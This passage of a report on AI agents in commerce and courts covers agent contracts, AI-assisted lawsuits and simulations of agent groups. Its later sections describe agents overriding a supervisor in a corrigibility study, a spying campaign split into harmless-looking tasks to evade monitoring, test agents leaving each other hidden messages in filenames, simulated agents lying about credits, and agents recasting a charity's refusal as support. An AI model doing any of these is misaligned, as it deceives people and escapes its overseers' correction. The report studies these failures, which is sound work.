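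Standard contracts written by people can create the same problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, thousands of British businesses claimed on insurance policies with similar clauses. The UK's financial regulator estimated that 370,000 policyholders could be affected and brought a test case on a sample of these clauses. The Supreme Court decided it in January 2021, less than a year after the first lockdown.

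A test case could also help the bakeries and mills, but only after someone realised that their contracts shared a clause. Insurers know which standard policies they have sold, but two firms whose agents negotiated in private may think their contract is unique. No trade association would be responsible for updating its wording.

### Does contract law need to change?

Those who think existing law is adequate can cite decades of court decisions about machines. In 1971, an English judge explained that a car park owner makes an offer through the ticket machine and a driver accepts it by putting in money. In 2007, another English court found that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued without referring them to anyone. The UNCITRAL guide also assumes that existing law can apply to automated contracts, and presents the model law as a way to remove obstacles.

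Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* takes a similar view but notes a practical difficulty. When an agent shops for someone, consent still exists but is harder to locate. A court may have to piece it together from the user's original request, their settings, the merchant's terms and the payment. The harder this is, the less certain it is what the parties agreed to.

Others think the gaps are larger. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the legal frameworks for deals between agents "simply don't exist yet". The article also asks what happens when an agent exceeds its mandate. One arguably did so in Project Deal when it bought its owner a snowboard they already had. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* asks how much power users give an agent when they click "connect your account", and who pays if the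 agent accepts the wrong terms.

Anthropic's statement goes too far if it means that no law applies. Under the Uniform Act, two programs can already form a contract. If the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake, the buyer would probably have to pay for the snowboard. The critics have a stronger case on how to divide losses between the user and the company that supplied the agent, since neither the Uniform Act nor the UNCITRAL law is meant to do this.

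Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) explains that an online seller's terms bind a consumer only if the seller has done enough to bring them to the consumer's attention. An agent may accept those terms without showing them to its owner. If showing them to the agent did not count as showing them to the owner, buyers could escape inconvenient terms by using an agent, but if it did, they could be held to harsh terms they had never seen. An agent can, however, read all the terms, which few human shoppers do.

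Firms can settle some of these questions themselves before their agents start to deal. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for this purpose, because new legislation will take time. The European Law Institute has not yet adopted the draft. Its main clause makes each firm responsible for its own system's actions, with several possible exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". Firms can choose among three definitions of this term, and these definitions would lead to different results if the bakery's agent exceeded its secret limit of $1.10 and agreed to $1.30.

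| An outcome is unexpected if it falls outside | Is $1.30 unexpected? |
|---|---|
| The limits in the firms' own contract | No, if the contract allows prices up to $1.50 |
| What the firms could reasonably expect | Probably not |
| The limits the user set for its own agent | Yes |

The third definition protects the bakery best but is the easiest to abuse. The mill cannot see the bakery's limit, so the bakery could keep the deal if flour prices rose and reject it if they fell. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer a version that reduces this risk by making the deal binding unless the bakery objects promptly.

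Clauses like these work only if both sides accept them in advance. An online marketplace could require all its users to accept them, so even agents that had never met would deal under the same rules. Agents outside such a marketplace would have to agree on how to handle mistakes before bargaining, or leave the question to a court.

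## What happens to courts when legal claims become cheap to produce?

The cost of going to court has long kept most disputes out of it. AI has made one part of the process, writing the documents, very cheap. The evidence so far comes from people who use AI to prepare their own lawsuits, and there is nothing comparable yet on agents that sue one another. It still bears on what agents might do, because their owners would take disputes to the same judges. Unlike an overloaded computer system, which can refuse most of the requests that agents send it, a court has to deal with every case, and AI-written filings don't help judges read faster.

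### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

Anyone in the United States can bring a federal lawsuit without a lawyer, under a right that dates from 1789, but it is hard to do. The complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, must explain why a federal court can hear the case, what law the defendant broke and which facts support the claim. For two decades, self-represented people accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners.

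Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million of these cases and 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's record that each mark a filing, order or hearing. The self-represented share began to rise about a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | About 11% |
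| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

A later count by the same researchers, reported in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), had reached 29,323 for 2026 by May. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides changed much less.

Each self-represented case also generated more docket entries in its first 180 days, with the average rising by 38%, from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Total entries per court from these cases rose by 158%, which implies that the number of cases per court rose by about 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 = 1.87). Most of the increase in total entries therefore came from the extra cases. Entries per case also rose by 23% when both sides had lawyers, who can use AI too.

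Courts have not slowed so far. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic. Judges and clerks may be working harder, or each filing may be getting less attention. Docket entries are a rough measure of work, because a one-line scheduling order counts as much as a 60-page motion.

Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, which handle over 90% of US civil cases and have simpler rules. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) covers a Stanford study that found signs of AI writing in more than a third of civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, not counting debt collection.

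### How much of the rise AI explains

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone got access to the same AI tools at once, so there was no comparison group without them. They could only compare the years before and after the tools arrived, and ask whether the changes look like something AI would cause.

The share of cases brought without a lawyer rose sharply in areas where this was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure. It barely changed in areas such as patents and securities, where writing the complaint is a small part of the work. The rise was also too widespread to have a local explanation, since all but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

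Shah and Levy also checked for AI writing by running 200 random complaints per year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Because the 2026 sample had only 200 complaints, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so the rate among self-represented people may be higher.

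The link between AI and the rise in self-represented cases is unusually direct in Vermont, where they went from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Immigration applicants filed nearly all the new cases, asking a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. Online guides recommended Vermont's small, fast court and explained how to draft the papers with AI. One applicant had Microsoft Copilot write a draft and then paid a lawyer $150 to review it.

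Each applicant had a real grievance and a good reason to choose a fast court, but a fast court may slow down if everyone chooses it. This is correlated behaviour among people, and AI agents that had all read the same guide could file their cases in a single morning.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy neglected other causes of the rise in filings. Filings were already rising in 2021, household debt was growing, and in 2025 federal agencies cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law. Debt is a weak explanation, because people who fall behind on payments usually become defendants, and the increase came from plaintiffs. The enforcement cuts may have added to the 2025 rise, but they came too late to explain the 2024 rise.

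The response also questions the detector's accuracy, since such tools can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not cover legal documents. But the detector flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, so it does not often make this mistake with complaints. It could still miss AI text that someone had edited.

Immigration policy further complicates the count. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a judge there expects the court's civil caseload to double this year, partly because of petitions from immigration detainees, which are among the case types Shah and Levy list. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that such cases at Australia's Federal Court rose from 477 to 861 in one year, though the court's figures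 do not link the rise to AI.

AI has very probably contributed to the rise in the United States. Nobody can yet say whether it accounts for most of it.

### More citations and more dismissals

Self-represented people are filing a growing share of federal cases, but there is little sign that AI helps them win. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a University of Miami study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found that their share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, then began to grow by about three percentage points a year. The share did not clearly jump when ChatGPT appeared, as one would expect if people learned to use it gradually.

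Cohen-Sasson then studied 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs, mostly to see how AI-assisted cases fared. Cohen-Sasson could not directly tell which plaintiffs had used AI, so the study flagged complaints that scored high on three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The table compares complaints filed after ChatGPT's release by people who did not use a court's standard form.

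| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiffs new to the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Finished cases that ended in dismissal | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Finished cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff wins, where a judgment named a winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins, about 3 in 47 judgments versus 28 in 333, could easily be due to chance. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but many recent cases are still open, and weak cases tend to end first.

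Cohen-Sasson suggests three reasons for the extra dismissals. AI may be better at supplying citations and formal language than at setting out the specific facts a judge needs. People may bring weaker cases when a complaint takes less effort to produce. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade someone that a weak claim is strong. The study cannot separate these explanations.

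Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in how self-represented cases ended. Before AI, judges dismissed about 60% of the cases resolved within 180 days, and afterwards they dismissed 63%. The two findings are compatible, because if one complaint in seven faced a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about one point.

### A contest in pages

A simple economic model shows how making documents cheaper to produce can create work for a judge without helping either side. The model is only an illustration and doesn't estimate what happens in real courts.

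Suppose the bakery and the mill are fighting over a payment worth V. The bakery files x pages and the mill files y, and each page costs c. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pages. The bakery's expected gain is:

Gain = V × x ÷ (x + y) − c × x

One more page raises the bakery's chance of winning by about y ÷ (x + y)². The bakery should keep adding pages until this extra chance, multiplied by V, is worth no more than c. The mill faces the same choice, so in equilibrium both file the same amount. Setting y = x gives V ÷ (4x) = c, and therefore:

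Pages per side = V ÷ (4c)

Spending per side = V ÷ 4

The second formula does not include the cost of a page, so if pages become ten times cheaper, each side files ten times as many and spends the same amount. The table shows this for a $40,000 dispute.

| | $20 a page | $2 a page |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per side | 500 | 5,000 |
| Spending per side | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Each side's chance of winning | 50% | 50% |
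| Judge's reading time, at two minutes a page | 33 hours | 333 hours |

Both businesses would be better off if each filed only 50 pages, but either could then gain by filing more. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and the judge bears much of the burden.

The tenfold increase depends mainly on the assumption that only each side's share of the pages matters. If extra pages swayed the judge less, both sides would file fewer, but cutting the price to a tenth would still multiply the number of pages by ten. There would be no tenfold increase if the judge looked only at the facts or stopped reading after 50 pages.

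The model also assumes that the two sides cannot settle, that they pay nothing for the judge's time, and that AI cuts their costs equally. If the bakery's cost fell to $2 and the mill's did not change, the bakery would file about 1,650 pages against the mill's 165 and win 91% of the time. Shah and Levy worry about a similar imbalance for federal agencies, whose opponents can now file cheaply while the agencies' cost of responding stays the same.

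Docket entries per real case rose by 38%, far less than the model's tenfold increase. But the model leaves out new cases, which account for most of the extra activity so far. Suppose each of the 5,000 bakeries has a $200 claim over a late delivery. None would spend $1,000 to pursue it, but all of them might if an agent could do it for $50, including the court's fee. If each claim took an hour of a judge's time, the claims would add 5,000 hours of work, or about two and a half years for one full-time judge.

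### What people without lawyers gain

Many of those $200 claims would be valid. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, points out that people never pursue most of their legal claims because getting to court is too hard. AI could let many more people pursue their claims, though Arbel fears courts may then do a worse job of deciding cases.

The contest model can also support the case for cheaper documents. Suppose a page takes $200 of a tenant's time to write without a lawyer, but only $20 of the landlord's lawyer's time. The tenant would win only 9% of the time, however good the claim. If AI cut the tenant's cost to $20, the chance would rise to 50%. The judge would have to read 1,000 pages instead of about 180, but the landlord would no longer have an advantage from lower costs.

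Some judges already see benefits in litigants' use of AI. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), Judge Scanlon reports better pleadings from people without lawyers, although some cite invented cases. Clear pleadings can save a court time, because judges have to read self-represented people's filings generously and often work out what the claim is. Judge Scudder sees great promise in AI for access to justice, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*.

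Self-represented plaintiffs rarely won even before generative AI. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that they lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Cohen-Sasson notes that if more people sue and the success rate stays the same, more people win. People may also value having a court hear their complaint, even if they lose.

It is less clear that the poorest people are benefiting. Courts waive the filing fee for plaintiffs who cannot afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. The number of poor plaintiffs may still have risen, since the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew by more than half.

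### How courts are responding

Some judges require people to disclose AI use. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* explains that a federal court in northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of any AI-assisted filing, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements. Following the Texas rule may make a judge suspicious of a sound argument, and people who ignore it may never be caught. Judges also learn little about a filing's quality from the statement, because someone who used AI to fix grammar has to make the same disclosure as someone who had it write everything.

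Federal courts have struggled to agree on their own AI rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes disputes over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI, and reports that officials are close to shelving the project.

Other courts limit what people can file. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing more documents in his case without a lawyer. He had allegedly flooded the trial court with papers, many written by AI (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A month earlier, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

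A ban on one person does little harm to anyone else, but that person may later have a valid argument and no money for a lawyer. Page limits affect everyone. In the contest model, a limit of 50 pages per side would leave each side's chance of winning at 50% and cut its spending from $10,000 to $100 at the lower price. In a real dispute, one side may have a more complicated story to prove, and a strict limit would hurt that side most.

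Judges can also fine people for false citations. In an Oklahoma case described by Bloomberg Government, a school district's lawyers asked for $7,000 after an employee's AI-assisted motion cited fictitious cases. The judge fined the employee $500. A small fine leaves the opponent to pay most of its legal costs, but a large one could ruin someone who trusted a chatbot and meant no harm.

Fines have not stopped people from filing fabricated citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings that contained them, and the number was still growing each year. When they tested whether AI could catch such errors, GPT-5, an older model, found 84.4% of the ones they had planted. But only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, judging by its overall score of 55.0%, which combines errors found with false alarms. A person who cannot afford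 a commercial legal database would have trouble telling which warnings were correct.

Rules aimed only at people without lawyers would miss part of the problem, because lawyers also misuse AI. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Florida appeals judges criticised a family lawyer in September 2026 for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

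Cohen-Sasson argues that courts should adapt, for example by training staff and sorting cases earlier, instead of banning litigants' use of AI. Some courts are trying to help people before they file. Stanford University (2026) is working with the Los Angeles County court to test AI help for tenants, and plans to measure what works and for whom. Good advice could improve a tenant's strong claim, but it could also stop a tenant from filing a hopeless one.

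Courts could also send more disputes elsewhere. In Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association recommends resolving more of them online with AI's help. Her organisation offers such services, so it stands to benefit. She acknowledges that resources vary greatly between courts, even within one state.

Judges have less freedom to use AI than the people who appear before them. Shah and Levy write that current guidance prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with it, and suggest relaxing this rule. Adding judges instead would require Congress to act, and it last increased their number substantially in 1990. If AI cut the judge's reading time per page to a tenth, it would cancel out the tenfold increase in the contest model. But a litigant could then hide instructions to the court's software in a filing,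 an attack called prompt injection.

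## Can collective outcomes be predicted before agents are released?

Courts learned how AI would change their workload only after people had started using it. A developer or marketplace would rather know the collective effects of its agents before releasing them to deal with thousands of others. Experiments on groups of agents can reveal possible failures, and sometimes the point at which they start, but are much less useful for predicting which outcome a particular market will reach.

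### Why testing each agent is not enough

Small errors can grow until they make a forecast useless. Suppose a forecaster knows the bakeries' total flour orders to within one kilo, and the error doubles each time the agents respond to one another. After 10 rounds, the forecast could be off by about a tonne, and after 20 by about 1,000 tonnes. Measuring today's orders a thousand times more precisely would keep the forecast useful for only ten more rounds, which agents could complete in seconds.

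Many agents also meet for the first time after release. A developer can test its model against copies of itself and against rivals' current models, but not against next month's models or instructions that owners haven't written yet. Even known models can form too many groups to test. If ten agents can each use one of four models, there are 286 possible mixes, and more than a million if it matters which model does which job.

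Finally, a group may lack a safety property that every member has. Five lorries can each be light enough for a bridge and still break it together. This can be predicted without testing the lorries as a group because their weights add up, but agents' behaviour often doesn't combine so simply.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people check its actions, correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that two agents that are each corrigible alone can both override their supervisor when they work side by side.

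The starting point is an older model of one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. It is unsure how much the action is worth to the person. Waiting helps because the person knows the true value and can stop a harmful action. But the person sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough that the action is worthwhile expects to do better by acting at once.

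Suppose the agent's estimates of the value follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and let k measure how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if m is no further from zero than this limit:

Limit = s² ÷ (2k)

When s and k are both 1, the agent waits if m is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts if m is higher, and switches itself off if m is lower.

Agrawal and colleagues then give two agents one advertising campaign each. A single marketing manager can stop either campaign, unless an agent launches without permission. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4 times what the first campaign would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with Agent 1's estimate first.

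| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents want the firm to profit, but they disagree about which campaign will be profitable. If the other agent is off, each prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But if Agent 2 launches, Agent 1 expects to lose 0.10 by launching and 0.18 by waiting. Agent 2 faces a similar choice if Agent 1 launches. The only equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice is for both to launch. If one agent waits, the manager can run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

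The proof compares how much each of an agent's actions adds to profit, given what the other agent does. If the two profits add up, the other campaign contributes the same amount to each of the agent's three options, so it does not affect which one is best. In that case, agents that wait when alone also wait together.

In the example, the combined profit isn't the sum of the two campaigns' profits. If Agent 2 has launched, Agent 1's launch adds 0.4 × (its own campaign's profit − the other's), which Agent 1 expects to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance of the added profit is 0.32, so the limit for waiting is 0.16, and Agent 1 launches. Even a small interaction can make an agent launch instead of waiting. If running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would expect launching to add 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5.

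The result assumes that the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. It also depends on a rather unreliable manager, who with k = 1 has a 27% chance of approving a campaign that loses 1 unit. If k were 0.4, that chance would be 8%, and Agent 1 would wait even if Agent 2 launched. Agrawal and colleagues expect the problem to be harder when agents answer to different people, but leave that case to future work. Their proof shows that corrigibility can fail in groups, but not how often it will, since they used no language models.

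There is some evidence that agents that are safe individually can cause harm as a group. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude agents in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that the tasks together formed a spying campaign. An agent could therefore have taken part even if it refused every request that looked harmful.

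The evidence is less clear from a case in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during security testing. The agents left one another messages in filenames and shared ways to break in. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. But Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may only have encouraged behaviour that individual agents had begun. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests.

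### A shared preference that no single agent had

A convention is an arbitrary habit that is useful because others follow it, such as driving on the right. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied how conventions form in groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each game, two random agents each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five games and weren't told they belonged to a larger group.

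Groups built on each of the four models settled on a single letter from ten options. Groups built on three of the models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed.

All the letters were equally good, but groups settled on some far more often than others. When agents could use the whole alphabet, this happened because most of them chose A from the start, which a test of one agent would have revealed. But in games with only the letters Q and M, new agents chose each about half the time, and the groups still favoured one of them.

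The early games of Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, show how this happened. In its first game, it chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is no clear preference. Agents almost always kept a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches in a row, agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time.

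By the third game, agents chose M 56% of the time overall. Two such agents match on M about 32% of the time and on Q about 19%, so M accounts for 62% of the matches. Agents keep letters that match, which increases M's lead in the next round.

Ashery and colleagues stress that it is hard to deduce this bias by studying agents in isolation. With only two letters, though, a tester could find it by giving a single agent a few invented histories and asking for its next choice. This gets harder with more letters because the number of possible histories grows quickly. Two games have 16 possible histories with two letters and 10,000 with ten.

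### How few agents can change a convention

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to convert the rest of the group. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One such agent was enough in a group of 48 built on Llama 3, while groups of 24 built on Llama 2 needed 16. In Llama 3.1 groups, agreement on the weaker letter collapsed without any of these added agents.

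In an earlier experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%. That figure could have been far too high or far too low for AI agents. If these shares applied to 5,000 bakeries' agents, someone who wanted to change a standard contract term might need to control 100 of them (2%) or 3,350 (67%).

The extremes are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three games and played in a larger group. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Choosing a letter is also a pure coordination problem, in which it doesn't matter to anyone which letter wins. Bakeries and mills, by contrast, would both like a standard contract but would disagree about its terms.

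### Five towns with the same start

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much richer simulation, in which five towns of ten agents each ran for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, for actions ranging from sending messages to theft and arson. They could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. Every town had the same jobs, resources and rules, including bans on violence, theft and deception. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

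| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crime | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate activity and real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all lost within four days | Rapid violence and arson | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | Proposals, but no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | Most active, but close to deadlock |

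The Claude town looks safest, but it also had the most confirmed deception, which a tester who counted only crimes would have missed. In 18 cases, agents there begged for credits, claiming to have none when the records showed they had some.

The mixed town is a simple test of whether results from single-model towns predict what happens when models are combined. It had two Claude agents, three Gemini, three Grok and two GPT-5-mini. If each agent had fared as its model did in its own town, the five Claude and Gemini agents would have survived, but only three of the ten agents did.

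Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. At the higher rate, they would have committed about 105 violations in the mixed town instead of 10. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. They also suggest that Claude agents picked up bad behaviour, but the evidence is weak, with only three violations in 8,168 actions.

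Knowing an agent's model was not enough to predict its behaviour either. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the third committed three.

Akkil and colleagues are more hopeful about predicting a town's outcome from its first days, because the towns' crime levels had diverged within a week. But they noticed this pattern after the runs had ended. Also, every agent in the Grok town was gone by day four, so there was little left to predict there after a week. A better test would be to use the first two days of new runs to forecast how they will end, then check the forecasts.

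### How far to trust a simulated society

Most of these experiments have too few runs to reveal rare outcomes. Ashery and colleagues ran each test up to 40 times. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found similar endings, but they report detailed figures from only one run of each. An outcome that occurs in one run out of 100 has a 5% chance of appearing in five runs and a 33% chance in 40. A 95% chance of seeing it would require about 300 runs, which takes a lot of computing if each run lasts 15 days.

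Instructions about an agent's character can also produce much of the behaviour that researchers observe. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* describes a simulated social network in which chatbots formed communities with others like themselves. Nobody had told them to do this, but each had instructions to play a certain character, and they seem to have inferred the behaviour from those instructions. Real owners will give their agents different instructions, so their agents may form different communities.

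In Emergence World, each agent had a role such as conflict mediator or risk researcher. The roles were the same in every town, so they cannot explain why the towns ended differently, but they may have affected the overall amount of conflict. The tools probably mattered too, because the agents had one for committing arson, which few firms would give a purchasing agent. Akkil and colleagues also chose cheaper models to keep costs down, and they warn against using the results to rank companies' models.

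Another limitation of simulations is that nobody in them loses anything real. A bakery that overpays for flour will change its agent's instructions or sue, but a simulated owner does neither. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which rebuilt Emergence World with enforced rules, points out that a single party runs every agent in such a simulated town, whereas in a real deal the buyer and seller each run their own. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* notes that the models' biases may make simulated debates less realistic.

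The AI Village, a long-running project by the research group AI Digest, comes closer to real use. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents from different companies that work together for eight hours a day, sometimes with people outside the project. The agents once built a website for checking whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International politely declined, but the agents recorded its reply as a sign of support. By the end, they were telling others that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

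Kozobarich argues that many such failures come from the group, because agents build on one another's records and treat agreement as proof. But the Village observations cover only one group, which changed over time, so they can suggest what to test but cannot establish what caused a failure or how common it is.

### What would count as an agent society

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody has yet built a true society of AI agents. They propose four criteria and give examples of systems that fail each one.

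| Criterion | What it requires | A system that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Individualised objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the group's | A team of agents that plan, write and review one program |
| Rules and governance | Shared rules for what agents may do and how to settle disputes | Agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules |
| Autonomy | Agents make their own decisions | Trading programs that follow fixed strategies |
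| Scale and complexity | A large population whose members keep influencing one another | Two or three agents haggling over a price |

By these criteria, the naming game has too few agents, and they lack individual objectives. Lee and colleagues also discuss a simulation with 10,000 agents, which was large enough, but its agents had cooperative goals and rules fixed by the designers. Lee and colleagues set no minimum size, but the ten agents in each Emergence World town would probably be too few.

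The criteria help in judging how closely an experiment resembles the system it is meant to represent, but they do not show which systems are dangerous. Agents trading for bakeries and mills on the open internet would not form a society because they have no shared rules, and that lack of rules could make their dealings more dangerous. Likewise, the flash crash happened even though the programs involved had little autonomy.

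Meeting all four criteria would also make an experiment harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in a very complex society, researchers may be unable to tell what caused an outcome. Ashery and colleagues could trace a group's bias back to the third game because the naming game is simple, though that simplicity also makes it very unlike real commerce.

### What can be forecast

Thresholds are often easier to predict than events. Nobody could have predicted that the book about flies would reach $23,698,655.93, but anyone who knew both sellers' multipliers could have predicted that the price would keep rising, because the product of the multipliers was greater than 1. A tester can likewise estimate the number of contacts above which hostile text would spread widely between agents.

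A small trial can still mislead if the full system crosses a threshold that the trial did not. Suppose one contact in five passes on the text. In a trial with 50 bakeries, each agent contacts four others, so an affected agent affects 0.8 others on average and the text dies out. After release to 5,000 bakeries, each agent contacts ten others, so the average rises to two and the text can spread. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that turn-taking rules may work for a few agents but fail when many flood the same channel.

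Averages can be predictable too. Ashery and colleagues compared their agents with a simple mathematical model of the naming game, and the model closely matched how quickly the groups reached agreement on average. The basic model treats all letters alike, so it could not predict which letter a group would agree on.

The average forecast can also be an outcome that never happens. Suppose the 5,000 bakeries' agents are settling on either Monday or Thursday as the standard delivery day, and each is equally likely to win. The average forecast is 2,500 deliveries on Monday, but the market will end up with nearly 5,000 or nearly none. A mill that hired enough drivers for 2,500 would have too few or too many. It would do better to list the possible outcomes and plan for each.

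Where demand varies more smoothly, a range is more useful. The correlation between agents' choices is hard to know in advance, but a planner could try several values and see which ones the system can withstand.

Some researchers list possible failures without estimating their likelihood. Darius and colleagues worked through detailed scenarios for an electricity grid and for social welfare. The risks they examined include trading agents that move as a herd, collusion in the energy market, and welfare systems that end up scoring people although nobody designed them to. Designers can use such a list to decide what to test and monitor, but not to decide how much to spend on preventing each failure.

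### What developers report before release

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. These cards are a natural place to report how a model behaves among other agents, but when Anderson reviewed the subject in August 2026, the only multi-agent tests in them were Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated contest between vending machine businesses, and some basic tests of ability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

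In that card, Anthropic lists "multi-agent orchestration" among the abilities it tested. Orchestration usually means that one agent divides a task among others and combines their work. A good result is useful to a firm that runs all the agents itself, but it is little evidence of how the model would treat a stranger's agent with opposing interests.

Anderson's count predates the newest models. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Anthropic's two models has a section on prompt injection. Resistance to prompt injection matters when an agent deals with strangers, but a developer can test it by showing hostile text to a single agent.

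OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider signs that the model knew it was being tested. Both cautions apply more strongly to groups of agents, which have many more possible settings.

Developers also publish relevant research outside system cards. Anthropic's experiments on price-fixing, sabotage and lying scouts appeared in a separate report in August, so a company may have done more testing than a short section in its system card suggests. But a bakery choosing an agent needs comparable results for each model. A card could report how often the model deceives, colludes or interferes when it deals with named rival models, although developers would need to update the figures whenever a rival released a new model.

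## What rules could keep large populations of agents stable?

Rules can make a market safer even when nobody can predict what it will do, just as a speed limit can make a road safer without a forecast of which cars will crash. Rules for AI agents can apply to the agents themselves, their dealings with one another, or the market as a whole, or they can work through law. In experiments, blocking harmful actions or making them unprofitable worked better than only instructing agents to behave well. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small simulations.

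### Making one agent responsible for the result

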